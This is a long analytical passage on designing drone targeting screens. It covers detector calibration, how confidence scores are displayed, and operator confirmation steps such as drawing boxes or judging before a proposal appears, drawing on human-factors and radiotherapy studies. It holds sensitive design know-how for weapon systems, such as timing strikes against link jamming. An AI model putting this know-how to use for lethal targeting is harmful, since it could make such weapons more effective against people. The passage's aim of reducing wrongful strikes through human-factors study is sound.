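Even a calibrated score gives only the probability that the box contains the class of object on its label. It does not show whether a truck belongs to a farmer, whether a tank has already burnt out, or how many vehicles the detector has missed. A good decoy is likely to get a high score because it looks like the tanks in the training pictures.

Developers also differ on what a calibrated score should match. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compares two conventions. Under the first, the score should match the share of boxes that are right, where a box usually counts as right if its overlap with the real object is at least 0.5. Under the second, it should match the overlap itself. In the paper's example, the boxes around two cars have overlaps of 0.74 and 0.48, so the ideal scores are 1 and 0 under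 the first convention and 0.74 and 0.48 under the second. An operator who sees 0.48 may doubt that there is a car, when the detector has only drawn the box badly. The designer has to ask the developer which convention applies.

### A hundred boxes in new terrain

Suppose, as an invented example, that a drone unit moves to new terrain, and an analyst later checks 100 boxes with scores near 0.9 against better pictures. Of these, 72 turn out right. The scores led operators to expect about ten wrong boxes, and there were 28. The detector is overconfident by 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 63% to 81%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. (This assumes 100 different objects. The same shed in 20 frames counts once.)

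The analyst then checks boxes with lower scores.

| Score | Boxes checked | Right | Share right | Error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.9 | 100 | 72 | 72% | 18 points too high |
| About 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 67% | 3 points too high |
| About 0.5 | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points too low |

Engineers summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of boxes. Here it is (100 × 18 + 60 × 3 + 40 × 15) / 200, or about 13 points.

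A designer has to check both that a confidence score is well calibrated and that it separates right boxes from wrong ones. Of the 200 boxes, 138 (69%) were right, so a detector that scored every box 0.69 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the operator choose between them. The scores in the table are hardly better, since boxes near 0.9 were right 72% of the time and boxes near 0.5 were right 65%.

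Calibration can also fail when the objects look exactly as they did in testing. Suppose that half of the tank-like objects in the test area were tanks, and that a box scored 0.9 was right nine times in ten. The evidence in the picture then turned odds of 1 to 1 into 9 to 1. If only one tank-like object in ten is a tank in the new area, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same evidence brings them to 9 to 9. The box still scores 0.9 but is right only half the time. Patriot crews had this problem in 2003, when nearly everything in the air was friendly.

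### Detectors in changed conditions

Recent tests confirm that calibration gets worse when conditions change. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors for self-driving cars, one using cameras and the other using laser scans, on normal street scenes and on scenes with ten kinds of artificial disturbance added. They also tried recalibration, in which engineers use a set of labelled boxes to measure how often detections in each score range are correct, then replace the raw score with that rate.

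| Average calibration error, in points | Camera, normal | Camera, disturbed | Laser, normal | Laser, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| After standard recalibration | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Recalibration reduced the error in every column, but the remaining error was at least twice as large in disturbed scenes as in normal ones. The good results also required a separate correction for each class of object. With one correction for all classes, the camera's error in normal scenes fell only to 7.5. A unit that uses one correction for trucks, tanks and people could have the same problem.

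Beemelmanns and colleagues also trained and recalibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and then tested it in Singapore. The error was 10.1 points with raw scores, 5.1 after standard recalibration, and 3.6 with their own method, which also adjusts the score according to how far an object's features differ from the training data. On the disturbed scenes, their method reduced the camera detector's error only from 7.4 to 7.2.

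Recalibrating a detector on the wrong pictures can be worse than not recalibrating it. Kuzucu and colleagues tested a detector with an error of 12.8 points. Recalibrating it on pictures of the same kind as the test set cut the error to 1.3, but recalibrating it on a different collection of everyday photographs raised the error to 14.2. A targeting unit could make the same mistake by correcting its scores with last summer's footage from another part of the front.

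Scores can also be too low. The review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that detectors in unfamiliar conditions may be overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the object's class, its size and its position in the image. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) studied a task close to targeting, detecting people in infrared images from drones. One common calibration training method teaches the detector to lower its score when a box's overlap with the person is below 0.5. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically has an overlap of only 0.30, although it plainly marks the person. The method therefore lowered scores that should have been high and raised the calibration error at every level of contrast between person and background, and the error was largest where contrast was lowest.

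Changes in light also affect the threshold. In an early-stage study of road scenes, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) aimed to miss no more than 20% of objects. The threshold that achieved this on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering it enough to get back to 20% produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, more than any operator could work with.

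Some newer detectors search for whatever the user describes in words, and their scores depend on the wording. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that, in tests on plants, the same object may score 0.78 under one description and 0.15 under another. If a targeting screen uses such a detector, an operator who types "armoured vehicle" instead of "tank" may change every score on it.

These studies measured detectors, not operators, and only the infrared images were taken from drones in anything like a targeting task. The errors will differ in size on a battlefield, but there is no reason to expect them to be smaller where an enemy is deliberately changing how vehicles look.

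### Box, system and label

"Confidence" on a screen can refer to several things, and experiments on one of them are weak evidence about the others.

| What the operator sees | What it describes | What it can usefully change |
|---|---|---|
| "0.87" beside a box | That box | Which proposals the operator checks most carefully |
| "Right 8 times in 10 in this area" | All of the software's proposals together | How ready the operator is to accept any proposal |
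| "High confidence" or "fully tested" | Either the box or the system, depending on the designer | Either of these, or neither if the words have no measured meaning |

In signal detection terms, a figure for the whole system can only help operators set their criterion, because it is the same for every box. A score for each box can also improve their sensitivity if wrong boxes score lower than right ones.

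An invented example shows how much scoring each proposal could help. Of 100 proposals, 20 are wrong, and the operator has time to examine 40 closely enough to expose any error in them. If the screen shows only a single figure for the whole system, the operator has no reason to check one proposal over another and catches about eight errors. If the software instead gives 40 proposals a low score and 17 of the errors are among them, an operator who checks those 40 catches 17.

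Confidence scores can also lead an operator to catch fewer errors. If the enemy puts out good decoys, which get high scores, perhaps only six of the errors are among the 40 low-scored proposals. An operator who uses the scores to choose which 40 to check then catches six errors, fewer than by checking 40 at random.

### Pilots told how sure the aid was

The best-known experiment supporting the display of changing confidence is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, which followed Sarter and Schroeder's icing study. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. McGuirl and Sarter told half the pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed the others its confidence, updated as conditions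 changed.

Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response did not work.

That result limits what the study can show about weapons. Part of the benefit may come from pilots who started with the wrong response, noticed that the aircraft was not recovering, and switched because they knew the aid's confidence had been low. An operator who has launched a munition at the wrong truck may have no chance to correct the mistake, so a score on a targeting screen has to help before the operator approves the target.

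### Identifying friend or foe

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studies a problem soldiers face that is similar to the one that killed the Tornado's crew. A soldier points a device at someone, and if no transponder replies, the device shows "unknown". The person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

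Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without an automated aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants what it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to treat targets as hostile more appropriately than those who had to guess. Reliance on the aid correlated with trust in it but not with beliefs about its reliability, so people can have a fair idea of how often a machine is right and still not act on it.

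This evidence applies to the figure for the whole system, not to a score on each box. It concerns the criterion (how readily a soldier shoots), which such a figure should affect. A soldier has reason to be readier to shoot if four in five "unknowns" are enemies than if half are, but neither figure helps the soldier tell which ones are friends.

*Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) moved the reliability information onto the display and tested four designs, which showed it as a pie chart or a random mesh, either together with the target's identity or apart from it. In a simulated battle, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability appeared together, and they told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment with brief still scenes, the designs affected how well participants told targets apart only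 at the lower levels of reliability. Placing the information where the operator is already looking is also sensible for a box on video, although neither experiment tested that.

### Different formats, similar results

The format mattered much less in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), where people judged whether a picture of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer and indicated how strong the evidence was. Across three experiments, this indication was a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression, or words combined with a spatial display. Performance was similar with all of them.

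Bartlett and McCarley found that people used the aid poorly. They compared participants with statistical models of how two judges could combine their evidence. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is guessing, an unbiased aid that is right 93% of the time scores about 2.95, and a hypothetical person who is right 77% of the time alone scores about 1.5. If the two make their errors independently, the best possible combination scores √(1.5² + 2.95²), or about 3.3, which means being right about 95% of the time. The participants' results fell well short of such an ideal and matched some of the least efficient models.

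These findings do not necessarily conflict with Neyedli's. In the coloured-dot task, participants have little to go on besides the aid and their own impression, and nothing competes for their attention, so it matters less where the information appears. But the dot experiments give reason to doubt that a better dial or a clearer font will fix how operators use a score.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that displaying a model's confidence helped people trust it more where it was more reliable, but did not by itself improve their decisions. They suggest that for decisions to improve, the person must also know something the model does not. If an operator sees only the same blurred shape as the detector, a low score shows that the identification is uncertain but does not help the operator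 resolve it.

### Overstated scores

A wrong confidence score could do more harm than no score if the operator cannot tell that it is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*. Participants followed the software too readily when it overstated its confidence, and rejected advice they should have taken when it understated it. They found it hard to notice that the stated confidence was off.

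In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people how well calibrated the software was. This helped them recognise poor calibration, but they trusted the badly calibrated software so little that they also ignored its good advice, and their decisions were no better overall. So correcting or removing the scores is better than warning that they "may be unreliable".

A displayed score can also affect how sure people feel about their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang, Liao and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. The effect lasted after people stopped working with the AI. It was weaker when people learned straight away whether each decision was right. Drone operators often don't get that feedback, since the video may end at impact.

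If a high score has already made an operator feel certain, that certainty is not independent evidence that the score is right. An after-action report that the operator was "sure" may partly reflect the detector's score.

These studies used general decision tasks in which no lives were at stake and no wrong acceptance was irreversible. They support the claim that overstated scores raise acceptance of wrong proposals, but do not show how large the effect would be on a targeting screen.

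### The West Point study

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) has the best direct comparison of future officers with civilians on a target-identification task. In May 2025, the researchers surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. The public sample came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024).

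Participants used the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five untimed practice trials with feedback, they did ten trials with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In the five easier trials, the picture showed enough to answer correctly. In the harder ones, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

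Participants gave a first answer and then received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The screen showed them their first answer again and let them keep or change it. In some trials they got no advice and could not revise. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

To measure automation bias and algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues used only easier trials with advice from the AI.

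| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right in practice trials | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Refused right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The first conclusion has reasonable support, but their percentages understate how often people accepted wrong advice, because the denominator includes trials in which the advice was right. A separate statistical model, which covers only the trials in which the AI was wrong, gives acceptance rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The gap between the groups is proportionally similar in both sets of figures.

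The finding on refusals is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials with advice. The table has 516, nearly all of them. The count of refusals therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the cadet had nothing to change. If the advice was right in half of the 516 trials, and cadets were right at first as often as in practice, the AI would have agreed with them in about 199 of those 258 trials. Cadets could then have refused correct advice in only about 59 trials, far fewer than the 229 refusals in the table. The 45% can't be used as a rate of algorithm aversion until the researchers clarify how they counted.

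The reason for the cadets' advantage is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and greater familiarity with AI may account for it. But in their own model, neither participants' AI background nor their attitude to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. Members of the public got 52% of practice trials right, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by following advice. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice results, but five practice trials measure skill only roughly. The groups also took the survey three years apart, and the cadets were mostly men and all from one American institution.

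### What "confidence" meant at West Point

The study also varied how the screen described the adviser. In the "high confidence" version, the AI or analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". In the "low confidence" version, it was still going through testing and training. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials with the high-confidence description and 4.6% with the low-confidence one. In the public sample, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

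The cadets were given a sentence about testing, not a score for each item. The researchers assigned that sentence separately from whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the one described as untested. Kahn and colleagues read the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and in real life tested software probably does deserve more trust. But in this experiment, the sentence made cadets more willing to change their minds without giving them a better reason to. Kahn and colleagues do not report how the extra changes divided between right and wrong advice, which a designer would most want to know.

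The overall switching rates also differ between the text and the tables. The text gives 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for the public, while the tables list 0.14 and 0.23, about twice as high. For cadets, the rates for the two confidence sentences average to 0.065, so they belong with the text's numbers. In both versions, cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public, so that comparison is safer to quote than any single rate.

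In the 2024 analysis of all 9,000 adults, the high-confidence sentence significantly increased switching. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with the least AI experience were slightly more inclined to reject the algorithm, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The lack of an effect in the smaller public sample is therefore weak evidence that young civilians ignore such labels.

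A buyer may need to know what tests the software has passed, and so may the operator before a mission, but words such as "combat-proven" or "validated" next to a proposed target on the screen push the operator towards accepting it, whether it is right or wrong.

### Number, band or no score

A confidence score in any format affects how operators treat the boxes as a group. If four equal boxes have 0.91, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.52 beside them, they become a ranked list, which Rovira's experiment showed protects operators less against wrong proposals. Making low-scored boxes fainter has the same effect and adds a risk of omission errors, since a small or distant person may have a faint box. Colouring boxes by confidence is worse still if the colours run from green to red, because red could mean either "certain" or "hostile".

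*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) draws on trials of several companies' drone-detection systems. It reports that simple confidence badges were easier to interpret than hidden numeric fields, and it favours alerts that show both severity and confidence, so that minor or doubtful ones stay unobtrusive. This is useful experience from screens similar to a weapon operator's, but it is not an experiment. The badges were easier to use partly because they were visible, so the comparison does not show that a badge works better than a number in the same place. Keeping doubtful alerts unobtrusive is safe only if the software does not give low scores to real threats.

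The main reason to show a confidence band instead of a number is that testing limits how precisely anyone can know what a score means. A tester would need more than 2,000 checked boxes at each value to support the difference between 0.87 and 0.84. With 100 checked boxes, a measured share of 80% correct has a margin of about 8 points either way, which is enough for only two or three broad bands. Each band should have a measured meaning from recent local checks, such as "about 9 in 10 right here" or "about 6 in 10 right here", because operators would each attach a different figure to "high". In the invented terrain above, boxes near 0.9 were right 72% of the time and boxes near 0.5 were right 65% of the time, so even two bands would mislead. There, the screen should show no score, and operators should be briefed before the flight that about three in ten boxes are wrong.

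A band, like a number, has to stay steady long enough to read. The score changes from frame to frame, and a box may go from 0.62 to 0.81 and back within a second. An operator who waits for a high value will eventually see one, and will accept the target on an unrepresentative frame. Averaging the score over a second or two removes most of this fluctuation. The software should also withdraw the band when conditions no longer match those of the local check, for example at nightfall if the check was done in the afternoon.

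A score for each box is worth showing when local checks confirm that it separates right from wrong proposals, and when the operator can respond to a low score by zooming in, asking for another sensor's view or letting the proposal lapse. The icing pilots could test the advice against how the aircraft behaved, but an operator watching a small grey shape for three seconds has no such check. In that case a high score can only persuade the operator to accept the proposal, and the software can make better use of the score by keeping doubtful boxes from becoming the single marked proposal. Where no local check exists, the screen should show no score, but the software should still record it with each decision so that somebody can later find out how often proposals scored at 0.9 were right.

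## Requiring the operator to look first, draw or adjust

When a confidence score can't help the operator, the designer can still change what the operator must do to accept a target. The LITAVR interceptor requires one press. A designer who thinks one press is too little evidence that the operator looked can require a second press, or have the operator name the object or draw their own box around it. Each of these steps takes time and gives a different kind of evidence.

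| Demand | What the operator does | What the action shows |
|---|---|---|
| One press | Presses a button while a box is highlighted | The operator pressed the button |
| Second confirmation | Presses again when the software asks "Are you sure?" | At most, that the first press was no slip |
| Naming | Picks the object's type, or a feature that identifies it, from a list | The operator has a view of what the object is |
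| Adjusting | Moves the edges of the machine's box | The operator accepts roughly that place |
| Drawing | Drags a new box on an image without marks | The operator found something there |
| Judging first | Says what is in the picture before any proposal appears | The operator reached a view without the machine |

Participants in the weapons experiments described so far only circled, clicked, pressed a button or chose between answers, so those experiments did not test drawing or adjusting. The evidence on drawing comes from image labelling and from doctors who outline organs on scans.

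### A second press

Office software uses "Are you sure?" dialogs to guard against slips, such as hitting "delete" when you meant "save". A mistake is a different kind of error, in which the operator presses the intended button but has misjudged the object. A second press helps with a mistake only if the operator looks at the picture again and notices something new.

Repetition makes that unlikely. Operators read the question in the first few engagements, but because it always appears in the same place and the answer is nearly always yes, they learn to make the two presses as one movement and stop reading the text. After that, the dialog may not catch slips either, because an operator who starts the movement by accident will tend to finish it. The system's log can show this. People need about a fifth of a second just to react to something new on a screen, so an operator whose second press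 follows the first faster than that has not read the question.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that people who check bounding boxes in image collections similarly tend to confirm whatever class the software proposes. Clear cases outnumber ambiguous ones, so the checkers settle into a pace or lose focus. People also commonly accept a proposal that sounds reasonable.

Suppose an operator handles 200 proposals, of which 190 are right, and accepts three of the ten wrong ones on the first press. If a second press is required to confirm, the operator will probably accept all three again, and will have made 190 extra presses to confirm decisions that were already right. The same person is looking at the same picture half a second later, and whatever fooled them the first time is still there. If the second press were a fresh look that also missed 30%, only about one wrong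 proposal would get through. Skitka's result with the word "Verify" also suggests that a second press would help little, since that reminder too depended on people choosing to look again.

A confirmation prompt is more likely to work if it is rare and specific. For instance, the software could interrupt only when the box lies close to the last reported position of friendly troops, and then show that position on a map. The detector's score should not be the only trigger, because a good decoy scores high and would not set it off.

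### Naming the object

An operator can accept a proposed class by pressing a button without judging the object, but has to judge it to name its class. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* describes a labelling task that requires naming. The researchers took 1,000 objects from each image collection, mixed the classes together, and had 11 people choose each object's class without seeing a proposed one. Because the right answer kept changing, nobody could get into the habit of pressing the same button. The researchers then compared these answers with the ones people gave when they saw a proposed class, and used the difference to correct for the bias that showing a class introduced.

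On a targeting screen, the software could draw a neutral box with no label and ask the operator to choose what is inside it from a list. The list should have no preselected entry and should include "can't tell". If the screen already says "tank" beside the box, picking "tank" from the list takes longer than pressing "accept" but doesn't require the operator to look any more closely.

The choice of question matters just as much. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. People rejected 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell. They rejected only 31% when spotting the error meant applying the rules about which emissions count, although those rules were at the bottom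 of every screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 seconds against 55).

A box around a bush resembles the wrong-digit error, because anyone who can see the picture clearly can tell that it is wrong. A box around a farmer's truck resembles the rule error, because the label "truck" is correct and the operator has to remember that being a truck is not enough to make it a valid target. If the operator had to choose from a list of vehicle types, they could pick "truck" and accept the proposal. A better list would have them choose the reason the object is a valid target, such as a visible gun, a military marking, or a report from another unit. The operator may still choose wrongly, but to accept the truck they would have to make a claim about it that somebody can later check.

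Choosing from such a list can also become automatic. If nine targets in ten have a visible gun, the operator will learn where "visible gun" is on the list and may select it out of habit. Shuffling the order would make this habit slower to form but cause more mistaken selections.

### Where the object is and what it is

A redrawn box shows that the operator knows where the object is, but not that they know what it is. Drawing a box may still look like the more demanding test, because the operator has to find the object and trace its edges.

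The usual measure of a box's quality, its overlap with a reference box (intersection over union), has the same limit. For example, a truck might fill a box 100 pixels wide and 60 high, while the operator's box sits 10 pixels too far to the right.

- shared area: 90 × 60 = 5,400 square pixels
- total area: 6,000 + 6,000 − 5,400 = 6,600 square pixels
- overlap: 5,400 / 6,600 = 0.82

Most tests would count an overlap of 0.82 as good. The score would be the same if the truck belonged to a farmer, had burnt out the day before, or was a plywood decoy, because the calculation doesn't depend on what is in the box. An auditor who finds that operators redraw boxes with an average overlap of 0.82 has therefore learned only that they can see the objects and control a cursor.

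Drawing a box catches some location errors. An operator who starts from an unmarked image will probably not draw a box around a shadow that the detector mistook for a vehicle. When two trucks stand side by side, the box shows which one the operator means. That choice should be clear before the tracker takes over, but a single click on the truck also makes it clear. On the Ukrainian drones with click-and-track software, a click already starts the tracker.

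Overlap is a poor test even of location when the object is far away. As with the tiny figures in the infrared drone images, an error of a pixel or two can push a box that plainly marks its object below 0.5, so a screen that required 0.5 would reject a careful operator's box because of an unsteady hand. Distance also makes it hardest for the operator to tell what the object is. That matters more than where it is, and overlap does not measure it.

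### Editing the machine's box or starting from nothing

Adjusting, in which the operator corrects a box the machine has placed, seems a sensible compromise, but it risks anchoring, the tendency of a final answer to stay near the starting point a person was given. An operator who would have drawn the box 30 pixels further left may move it by only 20.

The closest evidence comes from radiotherapy. Before treatment, doctors outline the tumour or organ and the structures around it on a scan, and software can now draw a first version. Researchers compare outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area (or volume) divided by the sum of the two. Dice scores are slightly higher than overlap, and the shifted box above would score 0.90.

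*Validation of Varian's SmartAdapt® deformable image registration algorithm for clinical application* compares the software's outlines with outlines that doctors edited and outlines that they redrew. The edited outlines matched the software's with an average score of 0.93. The redrawn ones matched less well in nearly every case, a statistically significant difference (p < .001). The researchers attributed this partly to ordinary variation between drawings and partly to a probable bias towards approving the software's output.

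Staying close to the machine's outline does harm only if that outline is wrong, so comparing outlines with an independent reference is more useful. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand, and two months later edited the software's outlines of the same patients. Three other experts jointly drew the reference outlines. The table gives the average Dice scores for the prostate.

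| Prostate outline compared with the reference | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Software's outline after editing | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Editing closed about two thirds of the gap between the software's outline and what each doctor could draw unaided. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, the edited outlines were mostly as good as the hand-drawn ones or better. Anchoring was therefore harmful where the image was ambiguous, as were the false boxes on See's radar images.

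Arjmandi and colleagues also found that the two doctors' prostate outlines agreed more when both edited the software's version (a score of 0.89) than when they drew by hand (0.78). Yet each doctor's edited outline was further from the reference than the one drawn by hand, so some of the added agreement came from the shared starting point. The same could happen when two drone operators adjust the same proposed box, so a match between their boxes is weak evidence that either is right.

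Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that, rather than anchoring on the outline, doctors may have judged it good enough and left it alone on purpose, since small differences rarely change the treatment once planners adjust the beams. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, and a study of two doctors and one program is a weak basis for any general figure.

*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, a small study, found no measurable effect on whether outlines were acceptable. Oncologists accepted 89 of 96 edited machine outlines and 85 of 96 hand-drawn outlines of the same structures (p = .39). This doesn't conflict with the other results, because anchoring to a good starting point can pull an outline closer to the machine's and still leave it acceptable.

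Hospitals accept the risk because editing the software's outlines saves a lot of time. *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy* reports that outlining everything in a patient took a median of 82 minutes without the software and 51 minutes with it, and the outlines made with it were slightly more accurate. But a doctor traces irregular shapes through dozens of slices of a scan, while a targeting box has four straight sides. An operator therefore has much less to gain from starting with a machine-drawn box.

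### How long a box takes

Fitts's law gives a rough estimate of how long. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts found that the time to move a hand to a target depends on the ratio of the distance to the target's size. In the version that interface designers commonly use,

time = a + b × log₂(D / W + 1)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the device. The logarithm gives the difficulty of the movement in bits.

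Suppose the cursor is 400 pixels from the truck. To click inside the box, the operator has to hit a target 60 pixels high, so the difficulty is log₂(400/60 + 1), or 2.9 bits. To draw a box, they first have to hit one corner, and if 10 pixels of leeway is acceptable, that takes 5.4 bits. Then they drag along the diagonal, 117 pixels, to the opposite corner, which takes another 3.7 bits. (With that leeway the overlap stays at 0.75 or better.)

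For a mouse, plausible round numbers are 0.2 seconds for a and 0.15 seconds per bit for b, with b rising to 0.2 for dragging because it is slower than pointing. For a thumbstick on a drone controller, a plausible b is three times as large. A designer should measure these constants on the actual controller.

| Action | Mouse | Thumbstick |
|---|---|---|
| Click inside the marked box | 0.6 s | 1.5 s |
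| Drag the machine's whole box 10 pixels sideways | 1.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Draw a new box from corner to corner | 1.9 s | 5.0 s |
| Move two corners of the machine's box by 10 pixels each | 2.6 s | 6.1 s |

Correcting both corners takes longer than drawing a new box, so adjusting saves time only if the operator can move the whole box at once or the box is already good. Corner handles may therefore slow operators down and also anchor them to the proposed box.

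The table covers only hand movement. It leaves out the time to look and decide, and it assumes the truck stays still on the screen, which it won't on video from a moving drone.

The delay matters most when the video link is about to fail. Suppose a drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres a second, and the operator can first make out a truck at 500 metres, but jamming cuts the link at 300. The operator has about seven seconds and spends three of them looking. Including those three seconds, a thumbstick click takes four and a half seconds and a box drawn with a mouse about five. A box drawn with the thumbstick would take eight, so the link would fail before the operator finished.

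Usually nobody knows when the link will fail. If it lasts 20 seconds on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment, the chance of losing it during an extra t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/20). Drawing with a mouse takes 1.3 seconds longer than clicking, so about 6% of the strikes are lost. With a thumbstick the extra time is 3.5 seconds, and about 16% are lost.

A designer can recover some of this by letting the operator work on a frozen frame while the tracker follows the object in the live video. Steering a cursor is easier on a still picture, but the tracker must then stay on the right object without supervision. Asking for the work earlier in the flight also helps, if the operator can see enough by then to do it.

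### Judging before the proposal appears

Drawing on an empty image makes the operator commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, an advantage that adjusting lacks. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps like this, which interrupt quick acceptance and make people think at the moment they decide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists, "time-outs" before a diagnosis, and the rule of naming an alternative diagnosis serve the same purpose.

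Much of the recent work builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed results from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, and in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main ingredient and proposed the wrong one, much as a detector might. Some people saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

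| Picking the right ingredient | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | no suggestion |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 72% | 67% | 40% |
| Correct on all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Buçinca and colleagues do not report the third row, but it can be calculated from the others, because the overall score is three quarters of the third row plus one quarter of the second. The third row explains why people followed fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs but did not improve their overall score. Scores rose 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and fell about five points on the rest.

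Even with forcing, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the 48% applies to all three together, not to judging first alone. A targeting screen could not copy the 30-second wait.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The differences in how much they trusted the system and wanted to use it were small and could be due to chance. The exception was people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks, who liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less but also gained the most from them. People handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a designer who chooses the screen operators prefer may pick the wrong one.

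### Experts who judge first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of having professionals make a judgment before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided for each whether any of 33 conditions was present. Eleven saw the AI's flags together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers, then clicked a button to see the flags and could change their answers.

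The radiologists who judged first agreed less with the AI, reporting 65% of the conditions it had flagged, compared with 71% in the other group. These figures don't show whether the flags they rejected were wrong. The error rates that Fogliato and colleagues report make it possible to work this out for conditions on which radiologists rarely disagree.

| | Flags shown at once | Radiologist judged first |
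|---|---|---|
| Accepted right flags | 89% | 92% |
| Accepted wrong flags | 41% | 36% |
| Missed conditions that the AI had also missed | 27% | 25% |
| Reported conditions that were absent and not flagged | 4% | 6% |

On these conditions, the radiologists who judged first made better decisions about the flags, and the extra errors came from conditions that nobody had proposed. Because one group had only eight people, none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance. On the more difficult conditions, the radiologists who judged first accepted fewer flags (64% against 73%), but the reference standard for those conditions is doubtful because experts disagree.

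The radiologists hardly ever changed an answer once they had given it. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They still seem to have been anchored, but now to their own answers. Judging first keeps the machine's errors from influencing the operator, but it also means the machine's output rarely corrects the operator's errors. A pilot who has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier may not change that judgement when the software labels it a bus.

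Radiologists also asked for help less often when they judged before seeing the AI's flags. If they reported a condition that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, compared with 11% when they had seen the flags from the start. For life-threatening conditions the rates were 9% and 22%. Operators who judge first may likewise not ask for a second opinion, so a disagreement between operator and software on a targeting screen should have a fixed consequence, such as holding the strike until a second person has looked.

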